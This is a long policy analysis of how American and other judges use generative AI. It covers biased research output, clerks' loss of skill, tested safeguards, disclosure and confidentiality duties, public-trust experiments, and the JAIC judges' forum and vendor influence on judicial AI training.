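Braswell warned that an AI tool may favour employers in employment discrimination cases because large firms publish more. A citation check would not catch this slant. Cyberjustice Laboratory, which summarised the same webinar as Butler, also attributes the slant to the amount of defence commentary online rather than to a deliberate design choice.

In the sales manager's case, a one-sided framework might emphasize real rulings that discount "stray remarks", comments that courts consider too remote from the dismissal to prove much. A lawyer for employees would start instead with cases in which the person who made the remarks had influenced the dismissal. A judge who saw only that one-sided framework might decide that the supervisor's remarks were weak evidence before she read them.

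The mechanism is plausible, but neither account of the webinar includes a test of it. Anyone could test it by asking several tools the same question a hundred times and counting how many of the sources each side's lawyers wrote. A tool that relies on court decisions should be less prone to this problem than one that searches the web, but it could still favor one side if judges write longer opinions when they dismiss a claim than when they send it to trial.

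Braswell's remedies are prompts that ask for diverse perspectives and contrary views, or that tell the tool to begin by asking her questions that might reveal her own bias. Asking for contrary views seems the most useful, since it would probably bring up the cases about influential supervisors. But she has to remember to ask, and she admits that her self-made checks work "imperfectly and inconsistently". An answer with five points for each side can also look balanced when the law clearly favours one of them.

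If both sides have good lawyers, their briefs are a better remedy, because the employee's lawyer has a strong incentive to find what the tool left out. A framework that favors the employer would do the most harm to an employee without a lawyer.

### Loss of skill

All this checking depends on people in chambers who can tell a sound legal argument from one that merely reads well. If clerks never learn to do that, the checks will get worse even as the tools improve. The early adopters whose interviews NCSC summarises feared that heavy reliance on AI would erode the skills of young lawyers and law students. Cyphert, who co-wrote the report on those interviews, asked at Braswell's webinar whether lawyers were losing a cognitive benefit of writing.

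The trials had different results. Julian Nyarko, a Stanford law professor, contrasted two of them in Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026). In a Cornell study, students who used AI on a first task did worse on later tasks and gave up sooner, while the Minnesota students showed no such harm. Instructions may explain part of the difference, since the Minnesota students had to read the sources and question the tool's answers, and people who copy the first answer probably learn less.

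Neither result shows how drafting with AI every day for two years affects a clerk. Schwarcz said there was still no data on long-term effects, which he considers the biggest risk, and he is cautious about letting first-year law students use AI.

A related problem could appear much sooner. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, argues that AI makes weak performers look adequate. A judge learns from her clerks' drafts how well each clerk understands the law and whose work needs the closest reading. If AI makes every draft competent, she loses that information. She could get some of it back by having clerks explain a case aloud, without notes, before she reads their drafts.

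### Which safeguards have been tested

Linking each statement to the passage it is based on has some of the best support. The Los Angeles tool did this, and its users became more accurate. But the trial compared the tool with no tool, so it doesn't show how much the links helped. Worledge and colleagues chose to include links because earlier experiments had found that people rely less on wrong advice when they can easily verify it. In other experiments, explanations without evidence that people could easily check increased reliance on wrong advice.

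Highlighting may be safer than summarising. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) tested AI summaries of legal complaints and AI highlighting within them with 206 law students. Highlighting cut the time the students needed by about 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting also keeps the parties' own words in front of the judge, though the tool determines which words stand out.

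Lectures on the assistant led the Pakistani judges to use a larger share of their prompts to improve and summarise text, and a smaller share to ask open legal questions, where hallucinations are more likely. They also submitted far more prompts, about 212 each compared with 25 for judges who had only the general course, so they probably asked more open legal questions in total.

The founders' main safeguards rest on good sense, and nobody seems to have tested whether deciding before drafting keeps a judge's ruling independent or whether asking for contrary views corrects a bias. Braswell has proposed building checkpoints into the software. The software would ask the judge to frame the issue, then show her version next to the parties' versions. It could also record her first instinct and show it to her later, or flag facts she was assuming. Braswell warns that a bad checkpoint could reinforce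 a judge's first instinct instead of testing it, and she wants someone to validate the design. In the essay *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman also argue that the design of the screen affects how judges use AI output, but they don't test this with an experiment.

The rule about deciding first would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give several hundred judges the same summary judgment file. One group would rule without AI. A second would read a subtly slanted AI memo before the file, and a third would write down a tentative ruling before seeing the memo. If the third group's final rulings matched the first group's, and the second group's did not, the founders would have good evidence that deciding first protects a judge's ruling from AI's influence.

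## Disclosure, confidentiality and public trust

The sales manager who sued over her dismissal can't tell from the judge's ruling whether the judge read the depositions or only an AI summary of them. No national rule requires an American judge to tell her. The federal interim guidance only suggests that judges consider disclosure, though local rules may require it, as Dixon and colleagues point out. Lawyers face stricter rules in a growing number of courts. In Miami-Dade County, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a filing has had to disclose it since January 2026, according to Benjamin's *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*.

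### Whether judges should have to tell the parties

The practical argument for disclosure is that parties can contest an error more easily if they know how it might have arisen. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) presents this as a matter of fair procedure, arguing that if AI output supports a judge's decision, the parties must be able to challenge the process that produced it. It also notes that small changes to a prompt can produce very different answers. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which treats models as a kind of survey of how ordinary people see things, would give litigants a right to know which model a judge used and how the judge prompted it.

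The old principle that justice should be seen to be done also applies. A litigant who loses and later learns that a chatbot wrote the judge's reasons may feel deceived, even if every sentence was correct.

Disclosing a judge's prompts would give parties much more than they get now. They have no right to see a judge's notes or a clerk's memos, and a prompt may show the judge trying out a view that she later rejected. Disclosing only which tool the judge used, and for what task, would reveal much less.

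At the webinar that Butler wrote up, Braswell said that compulsory disclosure "creates a chilling effect" when judges need to engage with AI to learn. Cyphert, the other speaker, also rejected compulsory disclosure. Braswell prefers voluntary openness, with judges explaining their use of AI in ways that help the public understand it. Her worry about a chilling effect is reasonable, because other judges will have noticed the critical footnote that followed Rodriguez's newspaper interview about using AI.

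But judges can learn to use AI on closed cases, where they would have nothing to disclose. Rodriguez did this when he had a tool write up a claim he had already decided. Voluntary disclosure is also least reliable when the parties most need it, such as when AI has introduced errors into a ruling. Neals and Wingate explained the AI errors in their rulings only after a senator wrote to them.

### Proofreading, summaries and reasons

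The case for disclosure is weakest for proofreading. If a chatbot corrects the commas in an order, the parties can read the final wording and object to any of it. A tool might alter the meaning by changing "could" to "would", but the mistake would be just as visible without a notice. If judges had to disclose proofreading, nearly every order would soon carry the same sentence, and people would stop reading it.

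Disclosure would help much more with a deposition, which is sworn testimony that lawyers take before trial. If an AI summary leaves something out, the ruling may show no sign of the omission. If the manager's lawyer learns before the hearing that the judge is working from a summary, he can read out the page on which a colleague recalls the supervisor joking about the manager's retirement. A notice in the ruling would come too late for that. Braswell's objection is also weaker here, because a rule could exempt judges who also read the transcript, and so deter them only from relying on the summary alone.

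Using AI to draft the reasons after the decision is the hardest case of the three. The parties can already challenge written reasons on appeal, whoever wrote them, so a notice would do little more than encourage them to check the citations. Yet they would probably mind this use most, since the reasons are the judge's explanation to the person who lost. Requiring a notice would also deter judges most here, because every losing party could quote it in an appeal.

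Judges don't disclose which clerk drafted an opinion, so a rule requiring them to disclose only AI use needs a justification. The best justification is that lawyers know roughly what clerks do, while some chambers don't use AI at all and others use it to write first drafts. That justification will weaken if AI becomes as familiar a part of chambers as clerks.

A rule requiring judges to disclose any "substantial" use of AI would be hard to apply. In the federal survey, fifteen judges reported using a listed tool and then said they didn't use AI in their work. A rule that named specific tasks would be more workable. A judge might have to tell the parties, before ruling, if she relied on an AI summary of evidence she had not read, or if a tool gave her facts or arguments that neither side had raised. Such a rule would not cover the use of AI for drafting, which people who care about whether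 justice appears to be done would consider a serious gap.

Courts could fill some of that gap by publishing what their judges may use AI for, without giving notice in each case. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* recommends this kind of openness to promote public trust in Australia, where distrust of AI is high. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary already publishes its guidance for judges online for similar reasons, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). The manager couldn't learn what happened in her case from a general statement, but her lawyer could use it to work out what to ask.

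### Duties that judges already have

Most state judges work under codes of conduct based on a model from the American Bar Association, and federal judges have a similar code. These codes were not written with chatbots in mind, but NCSC's *AI & the courts*, interim guidance from a joint team of state chief justices and court administrators, applies the model code to AI. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board has done the same with its state's version.

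Rule 2.5 requires judges to work competently. The Pennsylvania board says that no judge has to use AI, but every judge has to understand the basics because lawyers, litigants and witnesses will use it. A judge who uses AI must know what the tool can and cannot do. Arizona has gone further with a rule specifically on judges' technological competence, the first in the country according to Esquire Solutions' *AI Drives Arizona’s First-in-Nation Judicial Tech Competence Rule*.

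Rule 2.12 requires judges to make sure that their staff act consistently with the judge's own duties. The Pennsylvania board believes that staff need to know which tools they may use and what information they may enter, and that a judge should allow AI only as far as she can oversee it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Wingate's chambers had no rules on generative AI when his law clerk drafted an order with Perplexity. Wingate is a federal judge, so the board has no authority over him, but a Pennsylvania judge in his position would struggle to show that she had followed its guidance.

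The board also recommends that chambers track their use of AI. Pennsylvania doesn't currently require anyone to disclose that use, but the state supreme court warns in its policy that disclosure may become mandatory. A log would be useful even if that never happens, because a judge who didn't know how her staff had used AI could not give an honest answer to a party who asked.

Rule 2.9(A) bars most ex parte communications, which are communications with a judge about a case that leave out one or more parties. NCSC's guidance says AI output could "arguably" count as outside information of this kind. The model code lets judges consult their own staff freely, but they may take written advice from an outside legal expert only after notifying the parties and giving them a chance to respond. A chatbot does not clearly count as either staff or an outside expert.

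If a judge uploads the briefs and asks an AI which side should win, the answer is much closer to a private opinion from a law professor than to a treatise, because it discusses the case in front of her. The parties have a good claim to see it. Treating every AI answer as outside advice would go too far, though, since judges have always read treatises and searched Westlaw without telling anyone.

Rule 2.9(C) bars judges from investigating the facts of a case themselves. The manager's judge stays within the evidence if she asks a tool to summarise the company's sales records, but not if she asks whether sales fell across the whole industry that year, because neither side has seen that evidence. A tool with web access can add outside information without being asked, such as a news story about the company, so judges would do well to turn web search off when they work with evidence. The background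 questions Braswell asks AI before a technical witness testifies come closer to breaking the rule than her other uses, because a general fact about how phones store data can decide a case.

The codes also protect public confidence. The Pennsylvania board thinks a judge would undermine that confidence by letting AI replace her own judgment about who is telling the truth or how to rule. NCSC's guidance adds that using a biased tool to screen clerkship applicants could break the rule on impartial hiring.

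### What happens to text typed into a chatbot

Unless a court runs a model on its own machines, whatever a judge types goes to a company's computers, and the company may keep a copy. With a consumer product, the company may also use the text to train later models, and Dixon and colleagues warn that some developers may sell or share it. The contract for an enterprise product normally rules out training on the court's text and gives the court some control over storage and access. Judges in England and Wales have had a private tool of this kind, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, on their work devices since April 2025, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025).

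Each chatbot precaution Schlegel recommends addresses a different leak. Opting out of training keeps a judge's text out of future models, but the text still goes to the company. The memory feature carries details from one chat into later ones, so in a shared account, one clerk's case could appear in another clerk's chat. Share links create web pages, and for a time some shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google searches. Schlegel is happy to leave on the setting that lets a chatbot refer to earlier chats because it doesn't affect training, but in a shared account it would presumably cause the same problem as memory.

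These precautions may be enough for a public brief, which anyone can already read. But a sealed filing might contain a child's medical records or the name of an informant, and no setting can undo a leak. Judges also sometimes read privileged documents in private to decide whether the other side may see them. English legal privilege depends on confidentiality, as White & Case's *Five things you should know about GenAI and litigation* explains, so the owner of such documents would have good reason to object if a clerk pasted them into a public chatbot.

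Draft rulings are also sensitive because anyone who saw one like Neals's CorMedix opinion early could trade on it, and a litigant who learned from a draft that they were going to lose could rush to settle first.

A prompt can reveal the ruling even if every uploaded document is public. In the drafting phase of Schlegel's routine, the judge tells the tool which side wins and why. Schlegel says a consumer product may suffice partly because most filings are public, but that reason applies much better to his neutral bench memo than to his later steps. Removing the parties' names, as Braswell does, helps a little, but unusual facts can still identify a case.

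Many of the 13 early adopters whom Cyphert and her colleagues interviewed kept confidential and sealed material out of AI tools, according to WVU Today. In October 2025 the English judiciary reminded judges not to enter private information into public AI tools and told them where to report accidental disclosures as data incidents (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2025). Slips will still happen, so a reporting route is sensible. A clerk who has pasted in the wrong file needs to tell someone quickly, and a policy that only lists prohibitions gives her a reason to keep quiet.

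### Judges who disclosed their use of AI

The best-known American example is Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* depended partly on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". In May 2024 Newsom joined the court's opinion in full and wrote separately about asking chatbots what the word ordinarily means. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Suggests Courts Should Consider Using "AI-Powered Large Language Models"* reprints his explanation that he wanted to "pull back the curtain" on how he had thought the issue through. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he repeatedly asked several models the same question and looked for what their answers had in common.

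Commentators welcomed Judge Newsom's *Snell* opinion. LawProse's *Judge Kevin Newsom’s Arresting Candor in a Momentous Opinion* recommended it as refreshingly unconventional, but warned that chatbots invent things. Calvert's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* (2024) placed Newsom at the leading edge of judges' experiments with AI. But his chatbot experiment posed little risk to the parties, because the court's ruling didn't depend on it.

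In *Ross v. United States*, both the majority and the dissent at the District of Columbia Court of Appeals discussed using ChatGPT in February 2025, according to LawNext's *Should Courts Use ChatGPT?* (2025). The appeal concerned a woman convicted of animal cruelty for leaving her dog in a car on a 98-degree day. Judge Deahl, who dissented, had asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in that heat for an hour and 20 minutes would plainly risk harm, "beyond a reasonable doubt", and it answered yes. The National Law Review reports that ChatGPT gave a more guarded answer on whether a car in an earlier case was worth more than $1,000.

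Because Deahl printed his question, readers can see that it included the legal standard and can ask whether a chatbot's yes means much. This scrutiny is the benefit that supporters of disclosure have in mind. But the defendant saw the exchange only after the court had ruled. A third judge, John Howard, wrote a separate opinion about the use of AI. According to the D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*, he now co-chairs the D.C. courts' AI task force, whose policy focuses on security and confidential information and requires training.

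In August 2025 the British tax judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had put AI to a more routine use, summarising documents. In a ruling on a request for more documents from the tax authority, he wrote, "I have used AI in the production of this decision," according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The use of AI in legal judgments* (2025). Whittaker's *AI use in the courts* describes his explanation as a postscript written for transparency. McNall thought the application suited AI because it was a separate procedural matter that he could decide on paper. He had heard no witnesses and did not have to judge anyone's honesty, according to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*. He also noted that judges are not generally obliged to describe their preparatory work.

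McNall's postscript is a good model for voluntary disclosure. In it, he explains what he used AI for and why he thought AI suited the task, and it's short enough that other judges could copy it. But none of these judges disclosed using AI to draft the court's reasons, which is the use people might mind most.

### Whether disclosure raises or lowers trust

In a survey of Americans by Rev, a transcription company, 63% wanted disclosure of any use of AI in a legal setting, and another 12% wanted it only for high-stakes tasks. "A legal setting" includes lawyers and court reporters, so the figures aren't specifically about judges. They also resemble answers about other institutions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 76% of people want employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers, and fewer than 6% disagree. People rarely turn down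 information when a poll offers it, so these results are weak evidence of how they would react to a notice in their own case.

Public knowledge of courts' AI use is uneven. In a law firm's online survey of 400 Californians in April 2026, 73% were unaware that courts use AI to help draft rulings, according to Kolmogorov Law's *Survey finds 73 percent of Californians unaware courts use AI*. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports that two months later, 31% of 1,000 Americans expected AI to shape judges' decisions to a large extent.

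Experiments give better evidence of how people react. For *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) recruited 1,800 people online, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentence. In each case the judge relied on expertise alone, an AI tool alone, or both. Participants then rated, for example, how fair they believed "the judge's decision-making process" was, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). They also picked words to describe what they had read, and the researchers scored each positive word as plus one and each negative word as minus one.

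| How the judge decided | Legitimacy (1 to 5) | Fairness (1 to 5) | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise alone | 3.32 | 3.44 | 7.20 |
| Expertise and an AI tool | 3.24 | 3.35 | 5.59 |
| AI tool alone | 3.14 | 3.21 | 1.41 |

A judge who combined expertise with AI scored less than a tenth of a point lower on legitimacy and fairness. These scales may understate the reaction to that judge, because each combines one question about the judge in the story with several about judges in general, and a single story is unlikely to change anyone's view of all judges. The word scores, which concern only the story, fell more clearly.

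Fine and colleagues' data only weakly support their suggestion that Black participants were more open to AI in court. Black participants gave higher legitimacy ratings overall, including to judges who used no AI, and the effect of AI on those ratings did not differ significantly by race. The pattern for fairness ratings varied between bail and sentencing.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) told each of 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or both together. Participants rated the AI's decision as less fair than the human's, but the joint decision as about equally fair. The two experiments don't really conflict, because with roughly 90 people in each group, this experiment could easily have missed a difference as small as the one in the larger study.

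Research outside the courts is consistent with Fine's results. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, April 2026) concludes that people trust someone less after learning that they used AI, because they expect a human to do the work. If that explanation is right, the loss of trust may shrink as AI use becomes ordinary.

So disclosure probably lowers trust a little, at least among people who would otherwise have assumed that the judge worked without AI. It might raise trust among people who already suspect that AI shapes rulings, if the judge discloses using it only for a timeline, but none of these experiments tested that. They also didn't test the case that should worry judges most, in which the judge doesn't disclose using AI and the parties find out later. Cyphert told Axios that public confidence in the judiciary was already at a historic low, and such a discovery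 would probably do more damage than a postscript like McNall's.

For an individual judge, though, disclosing AI use brings a small but certain penalty, and undisclosed use is unlikely to be discovered. Under Braswell's voluntary approach, the most open judges may therefore lose some trust, while colleagues who use AI just as much and stay silent lose none. If every judge had to give a short notice for the same few tasks, that loss would be spread among them, and litigants would have less reason to read one judge's notice as an admission that something was wrong.

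## Whether a voluntary, closed forum can change what judges do

JAIC's founders expect judges to learn more about AI from one another than from a rule or a lecture. They reason that judges will admit what they don't know only among other judges, that these candid conversations will spread practical knowledge from court to court, and that judges with this knowledge will make fewer errors and write better policies. The evidence for this is thin. Research has shown that courses can change how judges work and rule, but it has not shown that conversations among judges reduce errors.

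### From candour to fewer errors

ABA Journal reported that Braswell expects a judges-only group to produce "much more candid dialogue". Judges in some courts do hold back. Nichole Patton, the Cook County judge, said in a Law360 article that she had no idea whether any of her colleagues used AI. Judges there take pride in saying that they don't, and some call it cheating. A judge in that courthouse with a basic question might well prefer to ask a judge they don't know in another state. But nobody has compared what judges say at JAIC with what they say when non-judges are present, and the founders talk freely in public.

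Sharing knowledge across courts is easier to justify. Rodriguez said in the same article that the federal courts have "basically 94 independent IT departments". One district can spend weeks vetting a product that another has already rejected, and a half-hour conversation could save that work.

What members learn must also reach people who never attend. An intern and a law clerk used chatbots in preparing the two withdrawn federal rulings, and neither could have joined JAIC. For JAIC to have helped, their judges would have had to join, learn something useful and pass it on.

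Schlegel's experience as a trial judge suggests that persuasion works on willing colleagues, while software and legislation can reach the rest. He told Smith and Sanders that he helped colleagues who wanted to copy his online calendar and left the others alone. After he moved to the appeals court, the text reminders he had set up for criminal defendants continued because they were part of the trial court's case management system. Judges disagreed about holding hearings over Zoom, and by his account the state then passed a law that lets people attend remotely unless the judge has good cause to refuse.

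### How many judges it reaches

JAIC had just over 400 members at last count. The United States has 1,738 active federal judges and, by common estimates, around 30,000 state judges. JAIC has therefore signed up a little over 1% of American judges, compared with about 0.6% when it had 200 members. The founders haven't published the split between federal and state members, but even if all 400 were federal, they would make up only 23% of the active federal judiciary.

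A small forum can still change what judges do if its members write the AI policies for large courts. One judge on a court's AI committee may affect dozens of colleagues who have never heard of JAIC.

The larger problem is that judges have to be interested in AI to sign up. The judges who most need training are probably those who trust a chatbot too much and those who wrongly believe nobody in their chambers uses one. Neither group has much reason to join. Others may find the subject daunting. Liam O'Grady, the retired federal judge, told Axios that it was "like learning a new language when you're 60 or 70 years old".

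Self-selection would also distort any attempt to measure JAIC's success. If members made fewer AI errors than other judges, it might be because careful judges were more likely to join.

Other programmes have given judges more incentive to take part. In the Pakistani trial of an AI assistant, Mehmood and colleagues gave certificates to judges who completed the training and promised the top 1% an invitation to a symposium in Zurich. About half of the country's trial judges enrolled, and more than 95% of those who enrolled submitted at least one assignment. JAIC offers only discussion, which avoids any awkwardness about gifts to judges but will mostly attract people who already want to talk about AI.

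### What an economics course did to judges' rulings

The best evidence that education can change American judges' rulings comes from a course on economics. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran a two-week programme whose lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. The institute paid for a beachside hotel and invited judges' families, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended. In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2024), Ash, Chen and Naidu matched the attendance records to about 200,000 appeals court cases and a million criminal sentences.

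Ash and colleagues measured how each judge's rulings changed after the course, relative to judges on the same court who had attended earlier or would attend later. A comparison with judges who never attended would have been misleading, because the two groups already differed and their rulings were already moving in different directions. The course was often full and admitted judges first-come, first-served, so the year in which a judge attended depended partly on luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so it is unlikely that attenders started to receive different cases.

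After the course, appeals judges used more economics language in their opinions and were about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies. District judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, even though the course did not emphasise criminal law. The increase for drug offences was smaller and not statistically significant. Ash and colleagues connect this to instructors such as Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs.

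This is good evidence that a course can influence what judges decide, including on subjects it barely covers. But JAIC's founders need evidence that education reduces mistakes, and harsher sentences are not necessarily more accurate. The closest support is an earlier study, cited by Ash and colleagues, in which judges with economics training were less likely to have their antitrust decisions appealed.

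Another result is less encouraging for JAIC. Attendees picked up economic concepts but used no more statistical language than before. If AI education works the same way, judges may leave with a new vocabulary and a more favorable view of the technology but the same checking habits.

The study has several limits as a parallel:

- It measures short-run effects, and the change in language faded over time.
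- It can't show how judges who never attended would have responded, and they are the group that JAIC will find hardest to reach.
- Some judges may already have been turning against the agencies before they took the course. Ash and colleagues could not fully rule this out.
- Two weeks of lectures is a much larger dose than a 45-minute discussion.

The 2024 version of the study found little evidence that economics language spread from judges who attended to their colleagues. An early draft (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2017) had reported that judges used more of this language after exposure to colleagues who had attended. If AI knowledge also stays with the people who attend, JAIC will reach few judges beyond its members.

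### Training judges to use AI

The Pakistani trial seems to be the only large experiment on AI training for judges. Its main course was six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with the assistant, and had to check its answers against the sources.

Judges who took this course used the assistant far more, and kept using it for longer, than judges who had the assistant but took only a general course. A detection program classified more text as AI-generated in their later opinions than in those of judges who had no assistant.

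The training clearly increased judges' use of AI. Its effect on errors is much less certain, because the trial's quality measures did not count invented or misdescribed cases. If a course halved the errors per use but quadrupled use, total errors would double. That could still be worthwhile if the judges also resolved many more cases, but it isn't what the founders are promising.

The trial also suggests how much teaching may be necessary. Its lectures took nine hours, as long as twelve of JAIC's longest pop-ins. A member who gets a place about every seven months would need nearly seven years to attend twelve. General meetings and reading would shorten that time, and an experienced judge may need less than nine hours. But a member who attends one pop-in a year is unlikely to change much.

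There seems to be no published evaluation of JAIC, or of any other AI training for American judges. JAIC could run one cheaply. When more judges apply for a pop-in than it can hold, the organisers could assign places by lottery. A month later, they could send every applicant a short record and a draft order that misdescribes a case and omits an important fact from the record. If the judges who attended found more of the problems than those who did not, the founders would have evidence that the session helped, without having recorded it.

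### What outsiders cannot see

Nobody appears to have published a criticism of JAIC itself, so the objections here apply to any closed forum for judges.

One concern is that judges may form norms in private. Suppose 20 judges at a pop-in agree that a judge who relies on an AI summary of depositions needn't tell the parties. The agreement doesn't bind any of them. But if one of them follows it in a sales manager's age discrimination case, the manager's lawyer won't know it exists and can't argue against it.

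A defender can reply that judicial education is often private, that judges already discuss their work privately over lunch, and that JAIC makes no policy. The founders' views are also easy to find in their 2025 guidelines and Schlegel's guide. These replies address any suggestion that JAIC is making law in secret. They are less convincing about its influence on norms, because members who help write their courts' policies can bring a shared understanding from JAIC to that work, and outsiders can't tell whether members have gone beyond what the founders recommend in public.

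JAIC could answer much of this objection without opening its meetings. The New York court system (2026) published the first annual report of its AI advisory committee, with findings, recommendations and policy proposals. JAIC could similarly publish a page after each session that lists the questions judges asked and any practice most of them favoured, without identifying anyone. Some judges might become more guarded, but anonymity should keep that effect small.

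Another objection is that sharing habits can spread errors. A prompt for finding evidence on only one side could pass from one chambers to fifty, and all fifty would miss the same kind of fact. Judges who worked separately would make more varied mistakes. But warnings spread in the same way. A judge who discovers that a product lists dismissed lawsuits as live could alert a hundred chambers in an afternoon. JAIC is likely to do more good than harm here if members test tips on closed cases before adopting them and discuss their failures at meetings as well as their favourite prompts.

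Enthusiasts may also set the tone. Braswell told Axios that people tend "to start from a place of fear", whereas JAIC starts "from a place of knowledge". This can unfairly make doubt sound like ignorance. The federal judge who banned CoCounsel after the clerks had tried it knew more about the product than many of its supporters. Schlegel, at least, is an enthusiast with limits, and told Smith and Sanders that he says no when people argue for going further than he would.

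The economics course shows why a varied list of speakers may not be enough. Its teachers included both liberal and conservative economists, but George Priest, who often taught there, recalled that the liberals had to teach subjects far from their own. "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous," he wrote. JAIC could do better by having the judge who banned CoCounsel lead a pop-in.

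### Other training, and who pays for it

Judges have several other ways to learn about AI. The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts created the best-known free course, AI Literacy for Courts. It has separate paths for judges and for each main group of court staff, according to *AI Literacy Curriculum Assists Judges, Court Personnel in Implementing AI Responsibly*, an announcement from the State Justice Institute, which funds improvements to state courts. Eight of the course's resources are for everyone. The topics include privacy, legal research, deepfake evidence and preventing hallucinations.

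Duquesne University's *AI and the Courts* is a series of classes for judges, and NCSC's *Court AI Implementers' Forum* is a network of more than 120 court professionals who work on AI projects. New Jersey's courts train people on the internal AI tool they built, and administrators travel around the state to teach in person.

| Programme | Who it is for | Format | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAIC | Judges | Unrecorded discussions | Its three founding judges, with volunteers |
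| AI Literacy for Courts | Judges and court staff | More than 20 videos, webinars, reports and guides, with questions to check understanding | Thomson Reuters Institute and NCSC |
| AI and the Courts | Judges | Four two-hour classes, one of them on judicial writing | Duquesne University |
| Court AI Implementers' Forum | Court professionals who build or introduce AI systems | Practical discussions and shared resources | NCSC and two court technology groups |
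| New Jersey's training | Users of the courts' own tool | Online and in-person sessions | The state's courts |

Unlike JAIC, AI Literacy for Courts can train the staff who do much of the research and drafting, and anyone can inspect what it teaches. But JAIC is better suited to questions that no course designer anticipated, such as whether a particular setting is safe or how to persuade a reluctant chief judge to adopt a policy.

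The concern about AI Literacy for Courts is commercial influence, because Thomson Reuters sells Westlaw and CoCounsel to courts. According to Thomson Reuters (2024), the company's head of product for CoCounsel and an AI consultant to NCSC hosted the consortium's first webinar for courts, in August 2024. A manager from the Thomson Reuters Institute moderated NCSC's *From theory to practice*, a webinar advertised as giving judges at least five low-risk uses they could adopt right away.

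Vendors also reach judges at conferences. WashU Law reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis demonstrated unreleased AI tools at a meeting of Pennsylvania's state trial judges. Law360's *Judges Say AI Can't Replace Human Judgment In Courts* (2025) reports that Everlaw's chief legal officer moderated a panel of judges at the company's conference.

A vendor can influence a class without telling judges anything false. A session on five uses of AI to adopt right away leaves less time for discussing whether to adopt any, and a vendor's head of product is unlikely to dwell on a rival's better test results. When Thomson Reuters and NCSC announced their consortium, they hoped American courts would lead the world in "responsible judicial AI adoption", according to Thomson Reuters. Many judges share that hope, but a company that sells AI to courts also profits when they adopt it.

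The economics course is also a useful precedent. Its founder, Henry Manne, recalled asking eleven major corporations for $10,000 each, with a pitch that stressed antitrust law. Ten paid within a few weeks, and the last soon afterwards. The companies evidently thought that teaching judges economics was worth paying for, and the later rulings against regulators suggest that business benefited.

None of this shows that AI Literacy for Courts favours Thomson Reuters products. NCSC is a nonprofit, the curriculum covers the risks of AI, and vendors often know their own products best. Courts can also find other sponsors. The State Justice Institute, for example, funded the NCSC guidance described in its *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025). As a simple safeguard, vendor-backed classes could include independent test results for the sponsor's products and its competitors'.

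JAIC has no publicly known funder. Rodriguez told Law360, "We've kept it free from vendors." It may not need much money, since volunteers, video calls and a small website cost little, but the founders could settle the question by publishing who covers its expenses.

They do accept publicity from vendors. All three appeared on a Thomson Reuters podcast, Braswell gave an interview to Everlaw, and a Thomson Reuters article about her webinar directs judges to JAIC's website. Publicity is not funding, but some members will have heard of JAIC through a company whose products they later discuss there. Members can at least discuss those products without the company present. A judge whose court has just bought an AI tool can tell her colleagues that it invents quotations, which would be harder at a meeting hosted by the vendor.
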